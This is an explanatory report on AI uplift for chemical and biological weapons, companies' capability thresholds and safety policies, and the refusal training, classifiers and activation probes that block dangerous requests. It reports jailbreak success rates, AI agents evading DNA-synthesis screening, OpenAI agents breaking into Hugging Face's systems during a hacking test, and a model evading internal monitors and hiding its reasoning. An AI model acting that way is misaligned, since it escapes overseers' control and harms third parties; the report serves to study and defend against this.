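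In 2025, Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, into three groups of eight. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did about as well as the search-only group.

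This supports two parts of the ASL-3 argument. The unprotected model helped novices plan, and a jailbreak can get past the safeguards yet return answers too poor to be useful. But with eight people in each group, a moderate benefit from the jailbreak could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic tested only one jailbreak and warned against assuming that others degrade the model as much.

The largest planning study appeared in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested a model before its release with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Most participants had to have taken at least one relevant college-level course, and no one with a completed degree in the field was eligible. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100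 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000. Some participants planned with the model from the start and some without it. The rest planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second, so the researchers could measure help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and each plan received four to six assessments.

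The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality rose by a tenth of its scale or more, and the rise was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not their science. Biology showed the least uplift. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other.

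The graders judged the model's instruction at least as good as an expert teacher's in 69 percent of the chemical cases, but the plans did not pass the test for material uplift. In biology the figure was 19 percent, and the graders' lowest average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6 percent. For radiological plans that estimate was 21 percent.

Amazon added training data and updated its content filters to address the radiological finding, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers tested it again. The results therefore describe an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the casualty figures are expert guesses. The rule was so demanding that the model could have had an effect without passing it.

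Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and design tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that both groups took.

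The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier hides low scores, since accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. The 12-point gain is substantial, but someone still wrong five times in six would struggle to finish a project in which every step must work. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so more skilled users could probably have got more out of them. In the same study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This is weak evidence about ASL-3 classifiers, because only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4.

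### The laboratory trial

A model's good written answers may not lead to working experiments. Batalis (2026), a biochemist writing for the research centre CSET, notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The same doubt prompted a trial in the summer of 2025. Models had begun to outscore virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, notes that it was still unclear whether novices could use them to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

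Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a common laboratory virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

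Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 percent). At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

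*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes this as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure. The planners had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models but poor evidence against a moderate one.

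Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many novices failed at one task because they used the wrong pieces of DNA. Many readers had taken the result as confirmation that novices lacked manual skill. The task required participants to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Only the remaining 29 had any chance of success at the bench, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original count would have put the success rate at 12 out of 56, or 21 percent.

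So bad advice explains part of what had looked like clumsiness. It is uncertain how much, because the people who chose the wrong DNA pieces might also have failed at the bench with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which is plausible, but a novice would still have to carry out the better advice. The choice of DNA pieces also bears on Anthropic's premise about long guidance, because it was a single decision at a computer that one correct answer would have settled.

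### Hands-on skill, materials and the size of the danger

Sceptics can accept that the models' answers are good but doubt that a lack of answers is what holds would-be attackers back. Laboratory work relies on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI uplift in biology is real but mostly digital, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that a good number of scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

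Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn to measure small volumes of liquid or keep samples sterile in days with a teacher and weeks without one, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They also note that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in a competition to engineer biological systems.

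The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, which supports Jia and colleagues. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that basic skills are enough. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows the hand movements. Automation may eventually matter more than better explanations. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

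Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle, which the trial did not test because participants received their equipment and supplies. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis, which turns a computer design into a physical molecule, a critical control point. But in one set of tests they cite, AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading the screening meant to guard that step. Sceptics who see materials as the bottleneck therefore have to assume that screening keeps up with the models.

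People who study national security are more worried than the novice trials alone would justify. Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70 percent said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That answer combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and both are opinions rather than measurements. The forecast is easier to defend, since the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Neither that trial nor the Amazon study included trained biologists, so sceptics can use them to argue that novices gained little, but not that experts would gain little.

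Even large uplift in a laboratory would not raise the danger by the same factor, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to release the agent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

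## Capability thresholds and the rules that require safeguards

The trials don't settle how much models help attackers, but developers still have to choose safeguards before each release. Many follow a scheme that took shape in 2023. If a new model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a dangerous ability named in advance, or if tests can't rule out that it has, the developer must have certain protections in place before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies based on such thresholds, including Meta, Amazon and xAI.

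The words "can't rule out" put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose the bread developer's threshold is the ability to teach a beginner to bake an edible loaf, and a few beginners succeed in testing, but too few to settle the question. If the rule applied only to proven ability, the developer could release the model without safeguards and keep testing. Anthropic adopted the stricter approach in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. It could not make that case for Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests.

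### What the thresholds and standards require

The threshold in question for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (that is, some training in science or engineering) to get, make or use CBRN weapons. A model at this level had to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, under which Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The standard had seven criteria:

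1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that staff have mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model, and keep the map up to date.
2. Defence in depth: build several layers of safeguards.
3. Red-teaming: show, by trying to break the safeguards, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly exceeds what other tools offer.
4. Rapid remediation: show that staff will find and repair breaches before these meaningfully add to an attacker's abilities.
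5. Monitoring: state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly.
6. Trusted users: set criteria for giving vetted users a less protected version, and show that other controls provide equal assurance.
7. Third-party environments: document how the model meets the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

None of the seven requirements contains a number. Anthropic did not specify the hours of red-teaming or the pass mark because the right mark depends partly on how quickly staff can detect and fix a jailbreak. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a given test result passes. The first safeguards also covered less than the threshold did, since the classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons.

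OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to the company's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI defines the levels separately for each field. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

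A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first level for CBRN weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a documented safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the company can deploy a model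 broadly.

### How the companies have changed their rules

Anthropic has revised its policy most often. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. In the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

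Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had led to these effects.

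For known chemical and biological weapons, the change makes little practical difference, because Anthropic still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the next threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic recommends a higher standard than it promises to meet. It recommends that developers make jailbreaks unreliable even for well-funded, well-staffed attackers, while its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses.

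Anthropic also reworded this higher threshold, CB-2, in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording describes a model that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting such a specialist. The weapon must also be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet. The change took effect two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Nothing published shows whether Anthropic's September models would also have fallen short of CB-2 under the old wording.

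Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report covering all its deployed models every three to six months. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, has been able to demand an outside review of these reports. But none of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so none of them requires the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5, which are among the model's most intrusive safeguards.

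OpenAI's current definitions date from the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. The revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

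Google's April 2026 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework mostly tightened it. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it has since updated, describes adding "tracked capability levels" in some fields alongside the critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these levels and a stricter security standard as welcome, but the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

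### OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development, so the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

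A second reason for caution was an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It then resumed on a smaller scale and held back certain larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, until it had set higher security requirements. It restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

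By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to concluding that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. The staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, all of which had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI based its conclusion on these results and the expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system.

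OpenAI decided that the safeguards had to cover both people using Astra for serious attacks and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, refused a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky, and extended its monitoring of those accounts across conversations. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice.

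OpenAI slowed down and published its reasons before the launch, which is better evidence than a promise. It is less clear how much of the delay the threshold caused, because the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also worked out much of its response to a Critical model only after it had one, although thresholds are meant to ensure that such decisions are made in advance.

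"Sufficiently" has no numerical definition, and OpenAI made the judgement itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. These abilities weaken one of the safeguards against unauthorised actions more than those against misuse, but they are still a concern because Astra's release depended on several layers of safeguards working.

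### Laws and government agreements

The companies wrote these rules themselves and face no legal penalty for breaking them unless a law imposes one. The European Union comes closest to requiring safeguards. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to define levels of risk, apply protections, and release a model only if they have judged the risks acceptable.

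The code also requires disclosure, mostly to the European Commission's AI Office rather than to the public. Developers do not need official approval to release a model. But under the Act, the Commission can ask them to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them if they do not comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It doesn't prescribe particular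 safeguards or let the state block a release.

SB 53 makes the promises partly enforceable, because the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The developer may change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with such laws, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

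On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers of safeguards: internal controls covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks; an internal team that checks those controls; an independent outside auditor; and a board committee that oversees the work.

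Trump called the accord morally binding, but it doesn't legally require anyone to install safeguards or disclose anything, and it creates no power to stop a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government does have other powers, such as the export controls it used on Fable 5 in June.

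Some AI companies want further legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of the most advanced development.

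### The developer as judge of its own model

Critics object that a company chooses the threshold, judges whether its own model has crossed it, and can rewrite the rule, all while it has a product to sell. In the first year of Anthropic's policy, for example, the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. The explanation is plausible and the breach was trivial, but a company can use the same procedure to relax a more important rule.

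The checks on such decisions are mostly internal. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Unless the Trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out so much that outsiders can't assess the risk. A report that raised concerns only about biological weapons would not meet that condition. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this doesn't cover whether the safeguards work.

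Defenders of the thresholds can reply that they have already changed what companies do. Anthropic put costly protections on Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra. Defenders can also argue that nobody yet knows enough to write fixed rules. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. Both replies have some merit, though a flexible standard is also easier to satisfy with a weak argument.

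*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, defends the February rewrite on narrower grounds. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This concern is well founded because every developer can make the collective action argument, and if all of them wait for their rivals, none has to meet the standard that Anthropic recommends.

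A company can also be more cautious than its rules require. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (reported in Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Holding back a product is a stronger signal than publishing a policy, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

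Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. In its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Neither California's law nor the White House accord gives anyone that power.

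## How refusal training and classifiers block dangerous requests

When developers decide that a model needs stronger protections, they rely mainly on refusal training and classifiers to block dangerous requests. They use both because refusals alone have so far been too easy for attackers to get around.

### Refusal training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company starts with threat scenarios when it builds refusal-training examples for biology, which include artificial requests, real conversations and mixtures of the two. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also builds practice environments where the model works as an agent, because a model that replies cautiously could still run a harmful command.

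Attackers rarely make dangerous requests openly, so OpenAI also uses adversarial training, in which other language models write prompts designed to get past Astra's refusals and Astra is trained to refuse them. OpenAI then tests Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacking model that was not used in the training. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity jailbreaks and 97.3 percent of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent and 5.8 percent.

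These gains probably overstate the progress. OpenAI had told the attacking models to break earlier GPT models, so the test set contained many prompts that those models were likely to fail on. OpenAI also ran the tests with its other safeguards switched off, so the results measure only one layer of protection. Under those conditions, Astra still failed to refuse about 1 in 12 of the cybersecurity jailbreaks.

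Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured what each layer added at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They tested several versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of prompts that people had written while trying to break the company's safeguards. The helpful-only version gave a harmful answer to about 16 percent of the prompts, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14 percent. Adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2 percent, and adding a second one on answers lowered it to 0.5 percent. Even the helpful-only version's rate was low, probably because many people had reworded their questions until they were no longer asking for much that was dangerous.

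The same researchers also built a set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, keeping only prompts that drew harmful answers from a model without safeguards. Of these, 86 percent succeeded against the refusal-trained model, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded with classifiers added. Both tests used a 2024 model whose refusal training was much weaker than Astra's, so the difference is probably smaller now. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also concluded that current refusal training is not robust enough, and turned to separate monitoring for Google's models.

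### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's method, Constitutional Classifiers, uses a "constitution", which is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and allowed content. In the bread example, the forbidden list might include mixing dough, timing a rise and scaling a recipe up for a bakery, while the allowed list might include the history of wheat, restaurant reviews and making toast. In the chemical version that Sharma and colleagues published, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry. The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one because, without it, a classifier tends to learn to flag anything that mentions flour.

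A helpful-only model then uses the rules to write thousands of training requests that cover the categories, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals from the answers. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a further model invents new attacks. Finally, the developers add many ordinary harmless conversations, which Anthropic bought from contractors instead of taking them from its customers.

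This method doesn't require real conversations with would-be weapon makers, which are rare and which a company would not want to circulate. It also makes the classifier fairly quick to change. When Anthropic decided that Fable 5's biology classifier blocked too much, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the rewriting took several weeks. The method's weakness is that invented conversations may not resemble real ones.

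The first published system had two classifiers, both small language models with extra training. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as the model produced it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer. Users therefore didn't have to wait for a check on the finished text, but the software could not take back words they had already seen.

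Training the answer classifier is awkward because each example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer, while the classifier has to produce an estimate at every token. One solution is to train each token's estimate separately against the label. Another is to use the highest estimate so far, which matches how the classifier will work in practice, since one high value is enough to end the answer. But this gives the classifier less to learn from, because only the highest-scoring token affects the training. Sharma and colleagues started with the separate estimates and gradually moved to the maximum. If sₜ is the estimate at token t, the value they trained on was

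pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

To set the thresholds, the developers tried many pairs of values for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit, for example, allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from a public chatbot dataset. Threshold choice has a large effect. An early prototype, which Anthropic tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, while the later system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

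That later system increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, prompting a general-purpose model to act as a classifier. This let more jailbreaks through, refused more harmless requests and cost more. Larger classifiers and more training data both improved the results, but larger classifiers cost more to run.

Even a good classifier can fail to block dangerous text if the software around it has a bug. During Anthropic's tests, one person appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result was due to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

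### Reading the answer beside the question

One of the two original classifiers checked only the user's request, and the other checked only the model's answer. An answer can be hard to judge without the request. For example, "Four hours at 24 degrees, then overnight in the cold" could be advice about yoghurt, varnish or bread. Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that exploited this gap.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed this gap with an *exchange classifier*, which first reads the request alone, as before, then rechecks the whole conversation every few tokens while the model writes its answer. The change required no new kind of training, because the existing request classifiers worked well when they received the answer too. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt. But a larger model now had to read the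 answers as well as the requests, which increased the compute needed for the checks by about 50 percent.

To save money, the researchers split the work between two classifiers in what they call a *cascade*. A small classifier screens every exchange, and a larger, more accurate one examines only those that the small one flags. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal, the small classifier can flag far more exchanges than users would tolerate having refused. Anthropic set it to catch the vast majority of known attacks and accepted that much of what it flagged would be harmless.

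If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one on all traffic takes about 0.33, because it uses about a third as much per exchange. The small classifier passes about 10 percent of exchanges to the larger one, which adds 0.10. The total is about 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

Anthropic actually reduced compute by more than this, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. Newer underlying models and more efficient software had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple calculation predicts.

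The small classifier accounted for 0.33 of the remaining cost of 0.43, or about 77 percent, because it had to read everything. Making the larger classifier cheaper would have saved little, so the next saving had to come from a cheaper way to screen.

### Probes on the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called *activations*, which the model uses to choose the next token. The activations contain a lot of information about the conversation, including signs that its subject is dangerous. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Because it reuses work that the model has already done, it needs less computation than a separate classifier, which has to process the whole conversation from scratch.

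The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives a raw score, which is positive if the probe leans towards "harmful" and negative if it leans towards "harmless". A standard function then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the activations at token t, W is the weights and b is the constant. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the model because probes on fewer layers missed more attacks.

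A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, and in a live conversation one high score could interrupt a harmless answer. So during training the researchers averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4. This gives the window a probability of about 20 percent, compared with more than 99.9 percent for the high-scoring token alone. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In the deployed system, the probe uses a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

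The probe has the same difficulty with labels as the earlier answer classifier. Two conversations might both begin with a question about types of flour. One goes on to a full recipe and is labelled "harmful", while the other goes on to the price of wheat and is harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a one-half probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is forbidden.

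The researchers' solution was to make mistakes count most at the points where the probe is most confident of harm. Training adjusts the weights to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. The loss here is a weighted sum of the penalties at each token, and a token's weight grows steeply with its smoothed score:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The setting τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

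Suppose an exchange has only three scores, −4, −4 and 3. If the exchange is harmful and the harm comes at the end, these are the scores the designers want. A plain average of the three losses would still be 2.69, because the low scores on the harmless opening would count as errors. The weighted loss is only 0.06. If the exchange is harmless, the final score is a false alarm that would have interrupted the user. The plain average would then be 1.03, while the weighted loss is 3.04. With the weighted loss, the probe can therefore give low scores until evidence of harm appears without a large penalty, but a confident mistake is penalized heavily.

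Probes add a negligible amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, the probe alone caught more attacks than the small classifier and almost as many as the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than they did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself. In the system that Anthropic built for public use, the probe screens every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the larger classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is a weighted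 average of the two raw scores, with slightly more weight on the probe:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. The classifier's negative score makes the result much lower than the probe's 3, and whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold.

Averaging two detectors' scores helps only if they make different mistakes, as with layers of defence. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by comparing how the detectors ranked the same attacks. The small classifier's ranking was closer to the larger classifier's than the probe's was. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also caught more attacks than pairing it with the small classifier, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, so the margins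 are slightly inflated. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the weights precisely.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate the model's internal workings. This is plausible, but the comparison of detectors doesn't test it, because the attackers had been trying to get past other safeguards. Better evidence comes from about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the complete system, in which testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

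The probe also replaced the compute-heavy first stage with one that uses almost no compute. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, so the total compute is about 0.055 in the units of the earlier example. That is about an eighth of the 0.43 for the two-classifier cascade, and Anthropic measured the same saving in practice.

| Anthropic's system | What it runs | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
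|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One on the request, a smaller one on the answer | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One on request and answer together | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier on everything, a larger one on about 10 percent | 27.8 |
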